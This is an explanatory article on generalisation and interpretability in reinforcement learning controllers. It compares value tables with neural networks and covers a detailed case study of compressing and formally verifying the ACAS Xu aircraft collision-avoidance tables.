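# Generalisation and interpretability in reinforcement learning controllers with neural value functions

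## Tables, networks and what each lets people see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, such as the position and speed of a car, and picks an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the surroundings change to a new state. The rule that the program uses to choose an action from the observed state is called the policy, or controller. Training aims to produce a controller that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots, energy storage and driving.

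Many controllers rely on a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from a given state. A more convenient version, the action value, written Q, estimates the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. Once good action values are available, the controller only has to pick the action with the highest one.

The simplest way for a designer to store these estimates is a value table, with one number for each state and action. Anyone can look up an entry, but the table holds no information about unlisted states. The alternative is a function approximator, a formula with adjustable parameters that computes a value from a description of the state. The best-known kind is a neural network. It produces a value for every state, including states that never came up in training, and it generalises if its values for those new states are good. But its parameters mean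 very little to a person reading them. Researchers disagree about whether a designer must give up readability to get good performance in new states, partly because they define "readable" differently.

### Learning action values in a table

Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, fills in a value table from experience. Suppose the learner is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry of the table. Saulières, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), writes the rule as follows:

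Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Each update moves the table entry towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance the entry moves. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, because a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. With an old entry of 2, a reward of 1, a best next value of 4, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is 4.6 and the new entry is 3.3.

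The target contains another entry of the same table, so the learner corrects one estimate using another. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the entries still converge with probability 1 to the values of the best possible controller. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite). It also assumes that the values are stored in a table, and Watkins and Dayan warned that the algorithm may not converge correctly if they are stored in other ways.

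Tables suit problems with few possible states. Most physical quantities vary continuously, so the designer must first divide each one into bins. With ten bins per variable, a state of n variables needs 10 to the power n entries for every action, so the position and velocity of a car need 100 entries and six variables need a million. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 variables, as a test task. At one byte per entry, its table would fill 100 petabytes per action. Training is arguably a bigger problem than memory, because the convergence proof requires repeated visits to each entry, and nobody can put a robot through 10 to the power 17 situations even once. Visiting one entry also leaves its neighbours unchanged, however similar their states are. Aircraft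 collision avoidance is a practical case in which researchers replaced a large value table with a neural network.

### Carrying a value over to a state nobody visited

A function approximator describes each state by its features and gives each feature an adjustable weight. In a linear approximator, the value of a state is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose state A has features (1, 0.8) and state B has features (0.8, 1). Both weights start at zero, so both states have a value of zero. The learner visits A, and the target is 1. The usual rule changes each weight by the step size times the error times the matching feature. With a step size of 0.5 and an error of 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.4.

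The value of A is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82. The value of B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80, although the learner has never visited B. In a table, the same update would have moved the entry for A to 0.5 and left the entry for B at 0.

If A and B are two stretches of the same straight road, this is useful, because the learner gets a good estimate of B without having to visit it. Suppose instead that B is the edge of a drop, with a true value of −1. The controller now rates the edge almost as highly as the road, so it does not avoid it. When the controller first reaches B, the target of −1 and the estimate of 0.80 give an error of −1.8, which changes the weights to −0.22 and −0.5. The estimated value of B falls to about −0.68, as it should, but the estimated value of A also falls, from 0.82 to −0.62, so the controller now avoids a good road.

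Weights of 5 and −5 would get both states right, and alternating visits would bring the learner close to them, but only after dozens of visits to each state. The difficulty is that the features, which somebody chose, describe A and B as nearly the same. Nobody can tell from the numbers beforehand whether similar descriptions stand for similar situations.

In a neural network, training also adjusts the features. The early layers combine raw inputs such as pixels or joint angles into new quantities, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these. If training includes both A and B, the network can learn to represent them quite differently. If it includes only A, the network computes the value of B from whatever features helped with A. Accurate value estimates on another stretch of the same road are weak evidence of accuracy on a road with a drop beside it. Researchers call conditions that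 the training did not cover out-of-distribution, and most of the hard questions about trusting a learned controller concern them.

### When estimates feed on estimates

A correction to a table changes only one entry, but a correction to a function approximator also changes the values of other states, including the ones that supply the next target, and the values can grow without limit. A textbook case has two states and a single weight w. The first state has the value w and the second has 2w. The only move leads from the first state to the second, and there is no reward, so the right weight is 0. If w starts at 1, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the first update to the first state has a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and an error of 0.8, so w rises to 1.4. That also raises the second state's value to 2.8, so the next target is 2.52 and w rises to 1.96. As long as the learner updates only the first state,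 every update multiplies w by 1.4. In a table with the same starting values, the first state's value would rise towards 1.8 and no further, because the second state's value would stay at 2.

In 1995, Boyan and Moore showed in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that such failures occur in ordinary tasks. They used value iteration, a method closely related to Q-learning that sweeps repeatedly over a set of states with a known model. They replaced its table with various approximators. Their values were costs, so lower was better. In the easiest task, a point moves about a unit square towards a goal in the upper right corner, in steps of length 0.05 that cost 0.5 each. The true cost of reaching the goal is a plane, 20 − 10x − 10y. The method diverged with a quadratic approximator, even though a quadratic can represent a plane exactly.

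The problem began in the early sweeps, when the cost estimates were level across most of the square and dropped only near the goal. The quadratic could not stay flat in the middle and bend down at the goal's corner without also dipping too low at the opposite corner. The next sweep used these low estimates as if they were correct, so moving away from the goal appeared to reduce the cost. The dip deepened with each sweep, and the resulting controller moved in the wrong direction.

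Linear regression on the same task reached the right answer after more than 500 sweeps, which Boyan and Moore put down to luck. In another task, an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A neural network with 80 hidden units diverged on this task, while local weighted regression, which fits each neighbourhood separately, converged. The local method diverged on a square with two costly puddles, even though it could fit the true costs almost perfectly. Being able to represent the right answer therefore did not prevent divergence. To prevent it, Boyan and Moore's algorithm avoided building on estimates. It assigned a cost to a state only after simulating a path from there to the goal and adding up the actual costs along it.

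Sutton replied the following year in a paper with the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. He reported good results on all of Boyan and Moore's control tasks and on a harder one, a two-link robot that swings itself up like a gymnast on a bar. His learner updated the states it met while acting, whereas Boyan and Moore had used a fixed sample. It also used several overlapping grids of tiles. Each state falls into one tile of each grid, and its value is the sum of the weights on those tiles, so an update usually affects only nearby states. Learning from complete actual outcomes, the kind of remedy Boyan and Moore had proposed, performed worst in his tests. Sutton also argued that memory need not grow exponentially with the number of variables, since some grids can ignore some variables and most regions don't need fine resolution. He used 18,648 tiles for the two-link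 robot, which has four variables.

Sutton's results show that divergence was avoidable on these tasks, but only with features whose reach a designer fixes by hand. They offer no guarantee for a network that learns its own features. Boyan and Moore could see what had gone wrong because they could plot the value function over two variables. Someone inspecting a controller with 17 variables cannot draw that plot, and cannot tell from a value alone that it is inflated.

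### What a person can read

Every value in a table is visible, and anyone can check one. Finding the pattern in a million values is harder, and an engineer will usually have to plot slices of the table to see it.

A linear sum of named quantities can be short enough to print whole. Kohler and colleagues do this for a controller of the underpowered car, which has three options at each step. With p for position and v for velocity, the score for pushing left is 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575, the score for not pushing is −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63, and the score for pushing right is −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054. The controller takes the option with the highest score. When the car is at rest at p = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. If the car is rolling left at 0.01, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. The switch at this position comes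 at a leftward speed of about 0.009. A reader can thus work out by hand that the controller pushes with the car's swing, which is how one rocks a car out of a dip.

Individual weights are less trustworthy as explanations than they look. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

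A decision tree chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares a quantity with a threshold (is the speed below 0.01?), and the answer selects the next test, until the path reaches a leaf that gives the action. In an oblique tree, each test uses a weighted sum of several quantities, which makes the tree shorter but each test harder to understand. Trees are a popular choice for readable controllers, used in 17 of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that train a readable model to imitate an opaque controller.

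Anyone with the file can also print a neural network's weights. But even a small network with four inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs needs 4,480 multiplications for a single action, and the intermediate quantities it computes have no names. A weight in the second layer determines how much one unnamed quantity contributes to another.

These differences are intuitive but hard to define. Lipton complained that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he proposed several more precise notions. The most useful one for controllers is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that produces the output in a reasonable time. Lipton wrote about predictive models and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, but Kohler and colleagues apply the definition to controllers with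 little difficulty.

Lipton noticed that simulatability can mean being able to follow one decision or being able to take in the whole model. A decision tree ten levels deep can contain 1,023 tests, but choosing an action uses only ten of them, so one decision is much easier to follow than the whole tree. An ordinary network uses almost all its weights for every action, so following one decision is nearly as hard as taking in the whole network. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact network. He also distinguished simulatability from decomposability, which requires each input and parameter to have an intuitive meaning of its own, so a short sum of heavily engineered features may be simulatable without being decomposable.

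Researchers who use the notion mostly enforce it by limiting size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees. Tests with people are rarer. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas and counted the correct answers, while noting that no standard procedure exists. Even someone with a perfect score, who can work out a controller's next action by hand, may not know where a hundred such actions will lead.

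### Reward, generalisation and proof

Discussions of a trade-off tend to treat three claims about readable controllers as one: that they earn less reward, that they generalise worse, and that they are easier to verify. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a controller may earn full reward on its training track and crash on a different one, and a computer may prove that a controller has some property even when no human can understand how the controller works.

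The usual reason to expect a loss of reward from limiting a controller's size or form is that the limit excludes some controllers, and the best of the rest can at most equal the best overall. Lipton also observes that linear models often match networks only with heavily engineered features, which make them much less readable. But training may not find the best controller, so a limited one may still earn more reward in practice, because a smaller class can be easier to search and a person who understands the model can correct it.

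Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticised a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling as explainability rises but was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results exposed errors in the data and led to significant improvements. In criminal justice, a model of three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest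 as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs.

All this evidence concerns prediction, where a model's output does not determine what it will face next. Rudin's condition carries over to some control problems, such as the underpowered car with its two meaningful variables, but a controller that works from camera images starts with no such variables. Her allies are cautious about control. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, lists interpretable reinforcement learning as the last of ten open challenges. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports both that list and the survey's principle that interpretability versus accuracy is, in general, a false dichotomy.

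Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that a shallow decision tree can be an optimal controller for mazes with k box-shaped obstacles and a goal to reach in the fewest steps. In a flat maze, lines drawn across the whole plane along the edges of every obstacle, plus two through the goal, divide the free space into rectangles with no obstacles inside them. Some shortest route always runs from the starting point to a corner of its rectangle and from there along corners to the goal. A decision tree can find the right rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, and then compare at most four corners, so its depth grows only with the logarithm of k.

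With 100 obstacles there are at most 201 lines in each direction, so eight tests per direction locate the rectangle. A single decision is therefore easy to follow, but the complete tree may have to distinguish about 40,000 rectangles, too many to grasp at a glance. Kohler and colleagues raise a similar objection, asking how Mansour and colleagues can ensure that such trees are interpretable. Mansour and colleagues' theorem shows that short decisions need not reduce reward in mazes, a weaker claim than their title makes. For Go, chess and Atari games, they left open whether interpretability reduces performance, since the absence of a known readable controller might only mean that no one has found one yet. When Kohler and colleagues measured the trade-off on benchmark tasks, the best compromise was sometimes a tree and sometimes a small network.

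Rudin also distinguishes a readable model from a readable explanation of an unreadable one. Researchers often train a simple model to imitate a network, which is called distillation, and they call the closeness of the imitation its fidelity. If a decision tree matches the network in 90% of states and is used to explain it, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which states those are. If the tree replaces the network as the controller, only its own behaviour matters, whether or not it matches the network's.

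We can infer little about how well a value function generalises from how readable it is. A value table can be read entry by entry but does not generalise at all, while the linear sum for states A and B was just as readable and generalised far too freely. Kohler and colleagues repeat an older argument for simple controllers, that limiting complexity keeps a model from fitting accidents of its training conditions. However, a network can learn similarities between situations that no designer would have thought to write down as a feature. These arguments don't establish how large either effect is, or which is stronger on states that differ in kind from those in training.

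The third claim concerns formal verification, a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. For example, one might want to prove that the controller of a simulated moon lander never thrusts towards the ground when the lander is already close to it. An ordinary decision tree suits this kind of proof because each leaf covers a simple box of states, and a program can check the boxes one by one. For networks, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This is a reason to expect trees to be easier to verify, but measurements of their advantage are unreliable. Kohler and colleagues object that earlier comparisons used quite different software for trees and networks, and their own experiment timed only networks. They also generated their 500 test properties per task at random, because designing queries that cover every risk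 remains an open problem.

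## Aircraft collision avoidance: a value table replaced by a neural network

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a family of systems that warn of a possible mid-air collision and advise how to avoid it. ACAS Xa serves large crewed aircraft and advises climbing or descending. ACAS Xu serves unmanned aircraft and can also advise turning. NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu on test flights in 2014.

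The designers of ACAS Xu computed a value table for the turning advice, and researchers later tried to replace it with a neural network. For most learned controllers, nobody knows the right value of any state. The ACAS Xu table gives a reference score for every state it lists, so anyone who has the table can count the network's errors.

### Seven variables and five advisories

The table describes an encounter between the system's own aircraft and another, the intruder, using seven variables: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder and the intruder's heading (both relative to the own aircraft's heading), the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory. Including the previous advisory helps keep the advice consistent from one second to the next.

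Each second, the system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

For each state, the table holds one score per advisory, the action value Q from the previous section. The designers computed these scores from a model of how encounters unfold, without trial and error in flight. They used dynamic programming, a group of methods that includes value iteration. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts.

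The full computation produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a version 180 times smaller, which leaves out states where the scores vary smoothly. It still has 120 million states and 600 million scores, and takes up over 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers are often old because certifying new ones is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues estimated that a replacement for the table would have to fit in less than 120 MB.

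The neural network has to reproduce the table's scores as well as identify the best advisory. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu considers several states that the aircraft might be in, weights each state's scores by the probability of that state, and picks the advisory with the highest total. It can also combine scores when there is more than one intruder. A list of best advisories would not contain enough information for either calculation.

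### Regression, trees and a network on the same table

Julian and colleagues first tried linear regression on the seven variables. Its root mean squared error was 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so predicting the average score for every state would have done about as well. Linear regression uses a weighted sum, which gives the intruder's direction the same effect at every distance, but an intruder straight ahead matters a great deal at 2,000 feet and very little at 50,000. Engineered features might have helped, but Julian and colleagues report results only for the seven raw variables.

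Decision trees did better. Each leaf stores the average scores of the table states that reach it, so a larger tree can approximate the table more closely. But trees of up to 100 MB still had a root mean squared error above 3 and chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states.

The network had seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs, one for each advisory. Its roughly 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, with about one parameter for every thousand scores in the table. The root mean squared error was 0.923, and the network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. Only the largest trees had a lower rate, and they were more than 40 times the network's size. Training took four days on four graphics processors. The targets came from a finished table and never changed, so training avoided the runaway feedback that Boyan and Moore had observed.

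The linear sum was the only model short enough for a person to read in full, and it was useless. This looks like good evidence for a trade-off between readability and performance, at least with raw variables. The choice between the trees and the network is different, because a 100 MB tree is also too large for a person to understand as a whole, and a single decision is easier to look up in the original table than to trace through a tree.

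### Protecting the order of the scores

A small error in a score can change the advice when the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, as they do in many states. Suppose the table has −3.0 for a weak left turn and −3.2 for a strong left turn. If the network's estimates are −3.15 and −3.05, each is off by only 0.15, but the network picks the strong turn. With estimates of −2.85 and −3.35, which are also off by 0.15, it still picks the weak turn.

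Ordinary training treats these two pairs of estimates as equally good, because it minimises squared error, which is the same whether an estimate is too high or too low. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss function, which multiplies the penalty when the network underestimates the score of the best advisory or overestimates the score of any of the other four. The multiplier is four times as large for the best advisory as for each of the others, to compensate for their number. In the example, the first pair incurs the extra penalty twice and the second pair not at all. The loss function still penalises every error, but it favours errors that keep the best advisory ranked first.

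With the ordinary loss, the network matched the table's advisory in only 72–74% of the states where the table's best advisory was a turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. Training the network only to predict the best advisory is a common alternative, but it would have discarded the scores.

The change could make ACAS Xu's online costs ineffective. The system uses these costs to adjust the scores during flight. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak turns, so that the strong alert doesn't end too early. An online cost of 2 removes a lead of 1 that "clear of conflict" has in the table, but not a lead that the network has widened to 3. Julian and colleagues solved this by applying the online costs before deciding which advisory the loss function should treat as best.

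### Flying the network in simulation

Julian and colleagues tested the table and the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The network, a compressed copy of the table, disagreed with it in 2% of states but performed better. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with the network, a reduction of 18%. The network also alerted slightly less often (in 53.1% of encounters, against 55.5%) and reversed the direction of a turn less often.

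However, the network took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. The system may have to handle 30 intruders and hundreds of possible states within one second, on slow hardware. Julian and colleagues tried deleting the network's smallest weights, but both error measures had doubled by the time they had removed 60% of the connections. The errors were also scattered across the plots, because a weight in an early layer can affect the scores of every state.

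They then divided the table by τ and previous advisory into 45 parts and trained a small network of about 11,000 parameters on each. These networks were slightly faster than the table. They had also revised the table's scores, because the old ones produced too many split alerts, in which the system declares the conflict over and then has to alert again. They tested the revised table and three versions of the small networks in 10 million encounters.

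| Controller | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Small networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| With one penalty computed separately | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first version of the small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a rule the designers had added to the table. If the previous advisory was a turn and flying straight on would bring the two aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the table subtracts a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict". On a plot of the scores, the penalty produces a band of values at −15 or lower next to an area of values close to zero. A network's output varies continuously, so it fits this sharp change badly,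 and trying to fit it caused errors far from the band as well.

Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it afterwards from the positions and speeds, which improved the network's scores everywhere. They had found the problem by plotting the table's scores beside the network's, with most variables held fixed. This method works without interpreting the network's weights, but it requires a table for comparison and someone who knows why the band is there.

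The final networks had fewer near-collisions, alerts and split alerts than the revised table, but 16% more reversals. The safety gain was tiny, at about 1,451 near-collisions instead of 1,472 if every simulated encounter counted equally. This supports the conclusion that the networks perform as well as the table, but is too small to show that they are safer. The 18% reduction comes from comparing the slow single network with the older table.

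### How a copy can outperform the original

Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the two systems handle encounters that fall between the table's grid points, as almost all do. Their table-based system uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so the advice stays the same until the aircraft are halfway to the next point, and then it may change abruptly. The network computes a score for the exact position, distance and speed. If the ideal scores vary smoothly between grid points, the network can approximate them more closely than the nearest table entry does.

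They give two example encounters. In one, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. In the other, it avoided one by turning the opposite way. Both are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it. A fairer test would have compared the network with a table that blends the scores of several neighbouring grid points, but their results do not include one. If blending gave the same improvement, the improvement would be due to interpolation in general, and a neural network would be only one way to interpolate.

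The network's disagreements with the table may also do little harm. When two advisories have almost equal scores, choosing the second-best is almost as good, according to the table. A count of changed advisories includes both these cases and the dangerous ones, whereas a simulation shows their combined effect on the flight.

The improvement is in states that lie between training states and closely resemble them. We can't infer from the simulations how the network would behave outside the table's range of speeds and distances.

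### Checking the advisories state by state

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, reported much less favourable results for neural networks. They wanted to replace the tables with an exact decision diagram and examined networks as the existing alternative. They compared the advisories of five networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with those in the ACAS Xu tables. The five came from a widely used public set of 45. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn.

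The networks almost certainly did not learn from the tables that Boniol and colleagues used, so Boniol and colleagues are probably wrong to treat this gap as a weakness of the networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had already used the public networks in *Reluplex* to test a method for proving properties of networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe them as compressing an early prototype. Boniol and colleagues cite the official ACAS Xu standard of December 2020 for their tables. Minutes from the standards body RTCA (2021) record its committee's work to get that standard approved for publication.

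The grids differ too. Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million states, while Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, about 450 million in total. The public networks cover nine values of τ, and the newer tables have ten. The scores also changed during development, as the revision to reduce split alerts shows, so a network that reproduced the old table perfectly could still disagree with the new one. The different grid does not by itself prove that the scores changed, since designers can sample the same underlying values more finely.

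Each public network is meant for one value of τ, but the newer tables contain all ten. Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they tested each network only on states with its own value of τ. If they did not, some of the disagreement would come from using a network on encounters meant for another of the 45.

Julian and colleagues still provide the best available measure of approximation error on turning states, because they compared their network with the table used to train it. Their large single network missed 6–10% of turning advisories, against 30–43% in the newer comparison. They give no such breakdown for the small networks, so we can't tell how much of the 30–43% is approximation error. Both comparisons still point to a weakness on turns, since the large network's error there was also higher than its overall error of 2.02%.

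Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, avoided the problem of versions by training networks on simplified open-source tables and checking them against every entry of the same tables. On average, the networks matched the table in 99.65% of states for turning advice and 97.77% for climbing and descending. The turning task was much easier than the real one because both aircraft always flew at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues also kept only the best of five training runs for each turning network. They note that the task is to memorise a known table, so the network does not have to do well on unseen data, as it would in most machine learning.

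An earlier study, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, reached agreement rates of 95.4% and 95.8% with its two best designs, according to Christensen and colleagues. It covered only encounters with τ at zero and a single speed for each aircraft. None of these four percentages is broken down by advisory, so they could all hide the kind of gap that Boniol and colleagues reported.

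### Why average accuracy hides the errors that matter

A high average agreement with the table can hide frequent errors in the states that need a turn. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the states in a table need no turn. A controller that never issued an alert would agree with the table in 95% of all states. A network that agreed with the table in 98% of the states that need no turn and 60% of the others would average 96.1%, even though it would be wrong in two out of every five states where the table calls for a turn.

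Large areas of the table contain only "clear of conflict" and are easy to learn because neighbouring states have the same answer. The states that call for a turn occupy smaller regions with complicated boundaries, where a slight change in angle or distance changes the best advisory. These states are harder to approximate, and they have little influence on an average that weights every grid point equally.

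Turning states are also far more common in dangerous encounters than in the table. The system issued an alert in more than half of Julian and colleagues' simulated encounters. An aircraft on a collision course will pass through the turning region, however little of the table that region occupies. The first version of the small networks alerted less often than the table and had more near-collisions, as expected if some of its errors were missed turns. A breakdown by advisory can reveal such errors, but it does not distinguish a weak turn replaced by a strong one from a left turn replaced by a right one.

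Averages over simulated flights can also miss rare failures. Bak and Tran found collisions with the public networks by working backwards from the moment of impact, assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. They then simulated random encounters. When the vertical separation was changing, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained an average of 0.07 near-collisions, or about one in 21 million, so most batches would have contained none.

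### Keeping a list of the errors

If a reference table exists, engineers can also correct the network's errors directly. Christensen and colleagues ran each network on every state in its table and stored the correct advisory for each state the network got wrong. During flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the state is not on it. The combination, which they call a safety net, matches the original table at every grid point regardless of how many errors the network makes, although more errors mean a longer list.

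Storing a network's errors can take more space than storing the network itself. For turning advice, the networks took up 3.2 MiB and the list of errors 1.5 MiB. For climbing and descending, the networks took up 1.4 MiB, but their errors, which occurred in 2.23% of states, took up 221 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would reduce that whole system to about 20 MiB. They warn that a system for the full operating range would be considerably larger than their prototypes.

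A safety net also removes some of the advantages that Julian and colleagues saw in the network. It moves each encounter to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory, so the network no longer smooths the scores between points. And because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks only to pick the best advisory, the networks do not supply the scores that ACAS Xu needs when the state is uncertain or there are several intruders.

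## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what the network will advise

Comparing a network with its table checks only the states that the table lists. The network also computes scores for every state in between, where a bad advisory could go unnoticed through millions of simulated flights. Formal verification can prove that no input in a stated range produces such an advisory.

### One linear problem for each pattern

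The hidden units of the public ACAS Xu networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes the sum on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Finding the largest value of such a sum over a range of inputs is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly.

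A verifier proves a property by searching for an input that violates it. The property holds if no pattern of active and inactive units allows a violation.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two hidden units. The first unit outputs a = max(0, x), the second outputs b = max(0, −x), and the network's output is y = a + b. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Two units have four patterns:

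| First unit | Second unit | Values of x that fit | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No pattern allows an output above 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If the range went up to 1.2, the first pattern would give a counterexample.

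Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most patterns never occur, because their conditions contradict each other. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units. Of the million or so patterns that 20 units allow, only 91 occurred in the square of inputs they studied. A verifier still has to find out which patterns can occur. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

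### How Reluplex avoids most of the splitting

The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It stores each unit's sum and output as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and then fixes one inconsistency at a time.

The algorithm can test whether the same two-unit network gives an output between 0.5 and 1 for some input between 0 and 1. All variables start at zero. The output y is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. Since y = a + b, it also raises a to 0.5. The first unit now has an output of 0.5 but a sum of 0, so the algorithm raises the sum to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second unit's sum is then −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct. Every condition now holds, so the algorithm has found a valid input, x = 0.5, without considering the four patterns separately.

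Sometimes repairing one unit keeps breaking another. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other. It also calculates limits on each unit's sum, which can make a split unnecessary. In the example, x is never negative, so the first unit's sum cannot be negative and the second's cannot be positive, which leaves only one pattern to check. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for these limits to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

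Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a solver for linear and related problems, answered three, and none of the other four answered more than two. The comparison favours Reluplex somewhat, because the other solvers had no built-in way to handle ReLUs.

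Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against accumulated rounding error do not guarantee a correct answer.

### Ten properties of single advisories

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. In these networks the scores are costs, so the best advisory has the lowest score. Six of the properties show the range of results:

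| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" costs at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2. For such an intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | Held on all |
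| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |

The other four properties held on every network tested. Of the two failures, only the one on property 8 exposed a fault in a network. The counterexample disagreed with the original table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property did not account for this.

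The proofs also cover fewer situations than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Proving it does not establish what the network will advise when the intruder is 2,000 feet away.

Verification has become much faster. Reluplex averaged 11 minutes per case (one property on one network) for property 3 and 2.7 hours for the cases of property 1 that it completed. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, report that a 2020 verifier could check each case of the first four properties within ten minutes, but took 1.7 hours on property 7. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tools typically settled a case on the same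 networks in 1 to 3 seconds, while slower ones mostly took 6 to 90 seconds. Some of the improvement comes from newer hardware rather than better algorithms.

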